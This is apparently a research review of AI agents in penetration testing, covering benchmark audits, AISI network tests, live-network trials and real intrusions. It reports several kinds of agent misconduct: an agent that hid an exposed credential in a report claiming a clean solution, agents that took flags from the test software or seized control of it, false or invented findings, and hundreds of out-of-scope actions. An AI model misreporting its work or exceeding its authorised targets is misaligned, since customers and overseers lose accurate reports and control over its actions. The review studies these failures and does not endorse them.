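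## Audits of the strongest current models

Claude Opus 4.8 solved every practice machine in Lovelace and colleagues' comparison, so those runs contain no failures to analyse. Researchers need harder targets, or many more of them, to find where such models still go wrong. For *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar ran current models against 54 vulnerable websites, read the logs of failed runs by hand, and presented the results at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026. Koyalwar works for ProjectDiscovery, which sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

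The websites came from the Argus validation benchmark, which has 60 targets, six of which were left out because they were broken. The prompt was little more than an instruction to hack the website, with no source code or hints. To solve a target, the agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which changed with every deployment so that no model could have memorised it. The models tested were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four open-weight ones: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Anthropic's stronger Mythos and Fable models were not included because their safety restrictions blocked the work.

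Together, the open-weight models solved 52 targets and the Anthropic models 48. Kimi K3 alone solved 45. Koyalwar reads nothing into the difference of four targets, since changes to the harness shifted the results by more than that. The failures are more informative:

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never found the vulnerability | 1 | 2% |
| The agent attacked the right vulnerability but did not finish | 46 | 85% |
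| Not explained | 7 | 13% |

The total of 54 failures, which happens to equal the number of targets, almost certainly leaves out some failed runs. Kimi K3 missed nine targets, and two models from another family solved 32 and 26. If those scores refer to the same 54 targets, these three models alone failed 59 times. Koyalwar calls the failures an "admissible set" without explaining what made a failure admissible.

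Even so, at most eight of the 54 agents (15%) had not found the right vulnerability. In Yu and colleagues' audit of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, 43% of failed runs tied the CVE to the wrong component, even though the agents had been given the CVE number. The newer models seem much better at working out what to attack, at least on websites.

They mostly did it by recognition. An agent would look at a page, write something like "this screams SSRF" and immediately test for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests for them. Koyalwar found that these guesses were nearly always right and took fewer resources than exploring the site systematically.

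But each agent started with the address of a single web application, so it had few services to miss. On the invented lab host, being able to recognize the backup program would not help an agent whose scan never reached it.

### Losing the attack in the last steps

In one failed run, the agent worked out the entire attack correctly but sent it with an unencoded ampersand. Web forms use ampersands to separate fields, so the server would have cut the value short there. In another run, the agent read the right hostname in a configuration file but then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one.

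Both are wrong parameters that software accepts without reporting an error. Mishandled special characters were also a common fault in PentestEval.

A third agent named the right CVE and technique three times over forty turns, but did something else each time. It never launched the attack, so it made no parameter errors. It resembles the older PentestGPT in Lovelace and colleagues' stalled runs.

Koyalwar does not break down the 46 failures any further, so it is unclear how many came from a bad value and how many from an attack the agent never tried. One person assigned all the labels, and in Yu and colleagues' study, the two annotators often disagreed about causes.

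It is also unclear how many of the 46 failures show a real limit of the model. An agent that fails to encode an ampersand once may encode it correctly on the next attempt. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating failures of ability from failures that another attempt or a larger budget would have fixed, and the two counts of ability failures differed by a factor of about five. For example, if one method counted 8 of the 46 failures as failures of ability, the other would count about 40.

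Koyalwar goes too far in concluding that a more methodical approach would have prevented only one failure, the discovery miss. Seven of the failures have no stated explanation, and a methodical tester would have checked the hostname long before the 24th request.

### Flags obtained by another route

In successful runs, about half of the solutions departed from the route the benchmark's designers intended. The agent found a genuinely different exploit in 27% of cases, though it is unclear from the source whether this is a share of all solutions or only of the unintended ones.

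Other solutions required no exploit. Six targets released the flag in response to ordinary actions, such as buying an item or requesting a page at an obvious address. These may be the six that Koyalwar excluded as broken, in which case they no longer affect the scores. Several agents took the flag from the software running the test instead of from the website.

An agent that finds a real weakness other than the one the benchmark's designers intended has still done what a customer would want. A flag copied from the test software is worth nothing to a customer but adds just as much to the score. Koyalwar checked some runs specifically for side channels, meaning routes to the flag other than the intended attack, and found that about a quarter used one. If a quarter of Kimi K3's 45 solutions also did, it would have solved about 34 targets as intended, and its score would fall from 83% to 63%.

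In one run, the agent's attack on the website's database was working by turn six. At turn eleven, the agent found an exposed credential and used it to get the flag. Its final report described a clean solution and did not mention the credential. The flag was genuine, so this is not a false success, but the report was wrong about how the agent got it. Yu and colleagues would not have counted this run as a success. In a real penetration test, the customer would have kept using a system with an exposed credential that the tester's agent had found but not reported.

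Some agents attacked the wrong machine. On one target, a model correctly identified port 4000 as belonging to the software controlling the test, then reversed that conclusion as its budget ran out. Another model sent that software a command and gained full control of it. Nobody had told either model that the test software was off limits. Koyalwar saw this mistake most often on targets with no solution, and every time the model had first concluded that the software was part of the challenge.

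Such mistakes can have consequences outside the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models, describes one of its exercises in *Incident Report*. Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

The strongest commercial models are among the hardest to audit. The causes of mistakes are easier to trace in open-weight models, because their logs contain the full reasoning. Anthropic's models return only a summary of their reasoning, and Koyalwar found that the summary left out most of what the audit needed.

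### A hardened network that two models always compromised

AISI has also run what may be the hardest test of this kind so far. Its Zero Energy network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier AISI networks, the designers planted a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the design went through a security review, as it would at a careful company.

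AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in July 2026, so the change from no successes to only successes took a few months. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

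The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the outer defences. The result is therefore little evidence of whether they would have found a way in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

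The lack of defenders on Zero Energy matters particularly for errors, because a failed attempt used up only time and money, and the agent had plenty of both. On a monitored network, a failed exploit or a series of wrong passwords can set off an alarm, and defenders may then lock the agent out.

The models had no internet access, which made the test harder because they could not download a published exploit or look up documentation. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search.

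### What a perfect success rate leaves open

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, it has a probability of *p*<sup>12</sup> of succeeding twelve times in a row. That probability falls to 5% when

*p* = 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.78

so the runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%, by the usual statistical standard.

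Even with a true rate of 100%, the model could still make errors. They might be rare, or the model might make many and repair them before they matter. For example, two hypothetical agents each have to complete 200 steps. Agent A almost never makes a mistake but can't repair one. Agent B gets nearly a third of its commands wrong at first but has up to three attempts to repair each error.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
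|---|---|---|
| Commands wrong at first | 0.03% | 30% |
| Chance that an attempt at repair works | – | 90% |
| Chance of completing all 200 steps | 94% | 94% |
| Average number of commands | 200 | About 267 |

The two agents have the same success rate, and only the number of commands shows that the second is less accurate. It would be much more likely to be detected on a network with alarms.

AISI's account suggests that its models were at least partly like the second agent. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. Any tool they repaired had failed at least once, and experiments on an unfamiliar system include wrong guesses.

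The run times suggest the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median, so a typical run spent about ten hours on work that the fastest run did not need. Some of that time may have gone into errors, but the network has no single intended route, so slower runs may just have taken a longer one. GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate as its successor but took nearly three times as long.

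A perfect record means that every run eventually found the services its attack needed, and that any model that chose an unsuitable exploit later found something that worked. But the models may have missed other weaknesses that they didn't need for their attacks.

Official risk ratings also don't show how often a model's commands fail. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, its published safety assessment, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest category. One criterion is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. A model can meet that criterion regardless of how many commands fail along the way.

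The rules for excluding runs can also hide errors. Lovelace and colleagues excluded any run that hit its limit on turns or decisions while the agent was still making progress. This makes sense for measuring reasoning, which was their aim, but it would also exclude a run in which the agent wasted half its budget on wrong parameters and ran out just before the end.

### Tests that the newest models still fail

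GPT-6 Astra does much worse on some other tests. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate the model and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices, no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |

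The two models performed almost equally well on short network tasks, but one always compromised Zero Energy and the other never did. Success on single tasks is evidently a poor predictor of success on a long attack. GPT-6 Astra never failed a short network task, but it failed 41% of its attempts at multi-stage attacks. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so most of these failures were on scenarios it solved in other attempts.

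GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor. This weak result supports the suspicion that tests on unmonitored networks overstate what these models can do.

Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, whereas AISI regards Zero Energy as a hardened network. They may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's hardest challenges use current commercial products, and many require the model to discover an unpublished flaw.

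Recent flaws are difficult even when the task is only to exploit them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the IT firm noze. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. If training explains the drop, a high score on old CVEs is a poor guide to how often a model will build a faulty exploit for a new one.

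Agents also still have trouble moving from one machine to the next. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 1,148 practice networks, each with three vulnerable machines placed one behind another. Of the runs that got into the first machine, 24.5% to 47.0% failed to complete the attack. If the other two machines are equally hard and success on one is independent of success on the other, the success rate on each is 73% to 87%.

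The way they built the networks suggests one reason. They chained together vulnerabilities that an agent had already exploited individually, then gave another agent the tested procedures and had it attack the whole chain. It completed only 62% of the 1,840 candidate networks. An exploit that works from the tester's own machine may fail from a captured one if a firewall blocks the return connection or the machine lacks a necessary program. Some of the rejected chains may have been impossible, so the failures may not all be the agent's errors. Still, an agent that reuses its old parameters on the next machine is likely to get some of them wrong.

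On Enigma, a practice machine that requires a longer attack, the obstacle was planning. When the maintainers of PentestGPT tried it, the model in charge kept ordering more scans and never chose an exploit. They attribute this to a tendency to split the work into ever smaller tasks. Exploratory runs by Lovelace and colleagues on the same machine with Claude Opus 5 also stalled.

Some of these failures may again come from the harness. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the consulting firm Booz Allen's ranking of 18 models, with a score of 13, which was 67 points behind Anthropic's Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

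## Live networks, real intrusions and practitioners' reports

Nearly all the tests so far used machines that researchers had set up to be attacked. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead used a large university's working computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. Nobody had planted weaknesses there, and nobody knew how many existed.

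Lin and colleagues gave ten professional testers up to ten hours each. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. One version used GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models in which Claude Sonnet 4 did the hands-on work. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends several sub-agents at a time to promising hosts, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and severity.

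| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

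The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo, which had captured a target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, stalled while still exploring. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid plan of tasks. They ran it on GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, so the model may have contributed, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about Incalmo's success on networks that its designers had built.

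### False reports and missed weaknesses

The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid, including one duplicate. ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were invalid, also including one duplicate. In one case, it tried a device's default password and received the HTTP status code for a successfully loaded page. It reported that it had logged in, but the device had rejected the password and returned it to the login form. Anyone using a browser would have seen this. ARTEMIS tried to reproduce the finding but evidently did not catch the mistake.

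ARTEMIS also missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. A TinyPilot device, which lets someone operate a remote computer through a web page, gave control of a Windows machine without a password. ARTEMIS found the device but had trouble using the graphical page. It instead looked up known flaws in TinyPilot, reported two minor misconfigurations and moved on. The agent had identified the right program but failed to try it out, so this was not a missed service in the narrow sense.

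Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that it had missed. They used five levels of hint and ran one trial of up to two hours for each combination of weakness and level. According to their table, the agent found the weakness in 8 of 20 trials, and found each weakness at least once. It succeeded in one of the eight trials that used the two vaguest levels. They conclude that the agent had more difficulty recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. One trial per combination is weak evidence, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which hints worked for TinyPilot.

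Koyalwar found almost the opposite with newer models, which usually attacked the right vulnerability and failed in the last steps. But each of those agents had one website to examine, while ARTEMIS had thousands of hosts.

The human professionals also missed a lot. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but most of these were each found by only one or two people. One professional noted an exposed directory server and never returned to it, while ARTEMIS investigated the same kind of server immediately. ARTEMIS also got into an old management server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

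Some other agents stopped too soon. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, on a network where professionals were still finding weaknesses late in their ten hours of testing.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Attackers cannot ask a target's IT staff to check their agents' findings. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, mostly with ordinary open-source tools, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

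According to the report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It may not have been a large obstacle. In the report's example attack sequence, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. An attacker can also test a stolen password by using it. A penetration tester has a harder job, because each finding needs enough evidence for the customer to act on.

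Anthropic does not say how many false claims Claude made or explain why most of the targets escaped. Claude's errors, the targets' own defences or Anthropic's ban on the attackers' accounts may have saved some of them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports criticism that the paper dwelt on what the AI could do and gave defenders little they could use.

### What incident reports from 2026 reveal

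A year later, attackers could download a ready-made agent framework. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes this open-source tool, which various groups have used in real intrusions since at least August. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. Some intrusions took less than three hours from initial targeting to privileged access.

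The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Security software did block some of its attempts to move between machines. The FBI's alert therefore confirms that such agents fail at some steps of real intrusions, but it doesn't show how often the agent itself was at fault, because security software can also stop an attack that the agent carried out correctly.

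The most detailed evidence comes from agent transcripts that attackers exposed by mistake. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts because the server that controlled the agents intermittently exposed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations and carried out extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. Bot Mutiny adds that neither CrowdStrike nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

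*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports an intrusion in which the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens of input for planning alone. A human operator directed the agents, which switched to another line of attack when blocked. The token count doesn't show how much of the input went into dead ends.

Google's threat researchers also see attackers testing agent systems that handle operational errors with far less human involvement, according to SecurityBrief Asia. If these systems work, errors will still be common in the logs but affect the outcome less, as they did for GPT-4o in Happe and Cito's study.

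Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating error rates because an investigation usually begins with an intrusion that somebody noticed. An agent that never found the vulnerable service may leave only a port scan that looks like thousands of others. Missed services are therefore probably the least visible error in these reports.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only users it caught, and Anthropic cannot see attacks run on other companies' models.

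### What testers remember

Penetration testers can describe failures that never reach an incident report. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the previous year. Respondents could name up to two problems they met most often. The table compares all users with those who mainly ask the model for help with small pieces of work and those who give it a goal and let it plan and act.

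| Frequent problem | All 159 users | Help with small pieces (18) | Whole goal delegated (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handling of complex environments and changing state | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| Misread environment or wrong direction of attack | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| Unreliable exploit | 31% | 39% | 18% |
| Wrong technical judgement | 27% | 17% | 33% |
| Action outside the agreed scope | 27% | 6% | 43% |

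These figures are shares of respondents, not of runs. Respondents could choose only two problems, so some may have left one out because others bothered them more. The low figure for unreliable exploits among those who delegate the whole goal might mean that their agents write better exploits, but it could equally mean that these users never see the failed attempts, which the agent repairs or abandons by itself.

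Respondents answered from memory, and the sample is not representative. The researchers recruited volunteers through security communities, and about 96% of the responses came from IP addresses in mainland China. Still, three quarters of the users reported checking a model's output substantially before building on it, which suggests they had learned to expect mistakes.

A widely reported industry survey is harder to interpret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, the security company Cobalt surveyed around 450 cybersecurity professionals in 2025 and 2026. In the June 2026 report, 78% of respondents said fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%.

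Cobalt sells penetration testing as a service, so it benefits if customers distrust full automation. The 78% also doesn't measure how often the tools missed something, since a tester who remembers one bad miss in a year counts as much as one who sees them weekly. The meaning of the 9% is uncertain too, because Infosecurity Magazine describes it as the share of organisations that rely on automation, while OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* describes it as the share willing to do so.

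False findings also take time to check. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, the vendor Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 practitioners who use AI tools, and only 20% had a workflow for sorting through large numbers of AI-generated findings.

### Forty testers under observation

Besides drawing on people's recollections, Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of a simulated company network. They paired testers of similar experience and let one in each pair use Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Although this was a lab study, those testers worked with the agent as they might in their jobs.

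The assisted testers averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the unassisted testers. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers found weaknesses on the internal network, as did three of the unassisted testers.

Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the assisted testers' 411 findings as unsupported by the evidence or duplicates of other results. The rate was only somewhat lower for people working without a model, at about 19% of 139 findings, based on the study's figures. The groups differed more in the amount of checking they created, since reviewers rejected roughly 105 findings from assisted testers and 27 from the others.

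Some mistakes in the reports would have misled a customer. One report described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another named the wrong host as the source of stolen passwords, so an administrator who followed it would have started repairs on the wrong machine.

The model also made the opposite mistake, ruling out a line of attack that could still work. It reported to one tester that it had exhausted its options on the outer network, but found a way in after the tester asked for a broader search. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped, so nobody knows whether it was correct.

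When the researchers ran the same agent without a person, it produced 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on a website that had many flaws to report but no way further in. One assisted tester started with the same website, saw that progress had stalled and sent the agent to another application, where it found a way inside. The unassisted agent's failure to move on resembles the planning failures in Deng and colleagues' study, and a count of findings would not have shown it.

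### Many inaccurate attempts

TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (2026) looks at the same behaviour from the defender's side. The security firm argues that frameworks such as ARTEX do not need unusual exploits or consistently good judgement, because they can follow up every lead. Earlier attackers often ignored an organisation's obscure internal applications because a flaw in one would be useful against only one victim, but an agent can examine them with little effort.

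An agent can make up for inaccuracy by making many attempts, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. If each attempt has a 3% chance, the agent needs about 33 attempts to reach 63%.

However, TrustedSec points out that repeated testing improves accuracy when the model uses the replies to revise its assumption, but not when it repeats the same mistake. An agent can also use many tokens investigating a false positive.

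Making many attempts also makes an attack easier to notice. TrustedSec recommends that organisations stop treating constant automated probing as background noise. They can set rules on which systems allow automated testing, at what rate, and who may approve exceptions. In the example, blocking the agent after ten attempts limits the less accurate agent to a 10% chance of success and the more accurate one to 26%. Such limits therefore hinder error-prone agents most, but an attacker can start again from a new address, so the limits mainly slow attacks rather than stop them.

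TrustedSec offers practitioners' reasoning, not an experiment, and nobody has yet measured how much a given limit reduces an agent's success.

### Errors that damage the tested network

On a live network, an agent's mistake can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can overload important services, as a denial-of-service attack would, and that a careless database attack can alter or delete records. Happe and Cito's planner often issued the same failing task more than five times in a row. If that task were a login, it could lock out an employee, because many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords.

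If an agent mistypes one digit of the invented host's address in the lab, it will probably get an error, but on a shared network the address may belong to another customer who never agreed to a test.

In the study of 40 testers, the assisted half took 505 actions against targets outside the agreed scope, and the unassisted half took 8. Scanning an entire forbidden subnet counted as one action, so these figures understate the number of machines involved. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but 15 of the 20 assisted testers went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. The agent working alone went out of scope 73 times.

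Some of these actions followed from a small misunderstanding. In one run, the model offered several next steps, and the tester picked one that was on a forbidden network. The model treated the choice as permission, and continued on that basis even after it noticed that the network was not on the original list.

None of the agents on the university network went out of scope or caused an outage. A researcher watched each run and could end it at any time, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. This supervision is expensive, and it limits what the study can show about unattended agents.

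Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the scope in software, for example with a gateway that refuses connections to any address not on the list. A gateway would have stopped the agent in the run with the forbidden network, regardless of what the tester had clicked. It would not prevent a lockout or a crash on a machine the agent is allowed to attack, so the tester would still need limits on login attempts and scanning speed.
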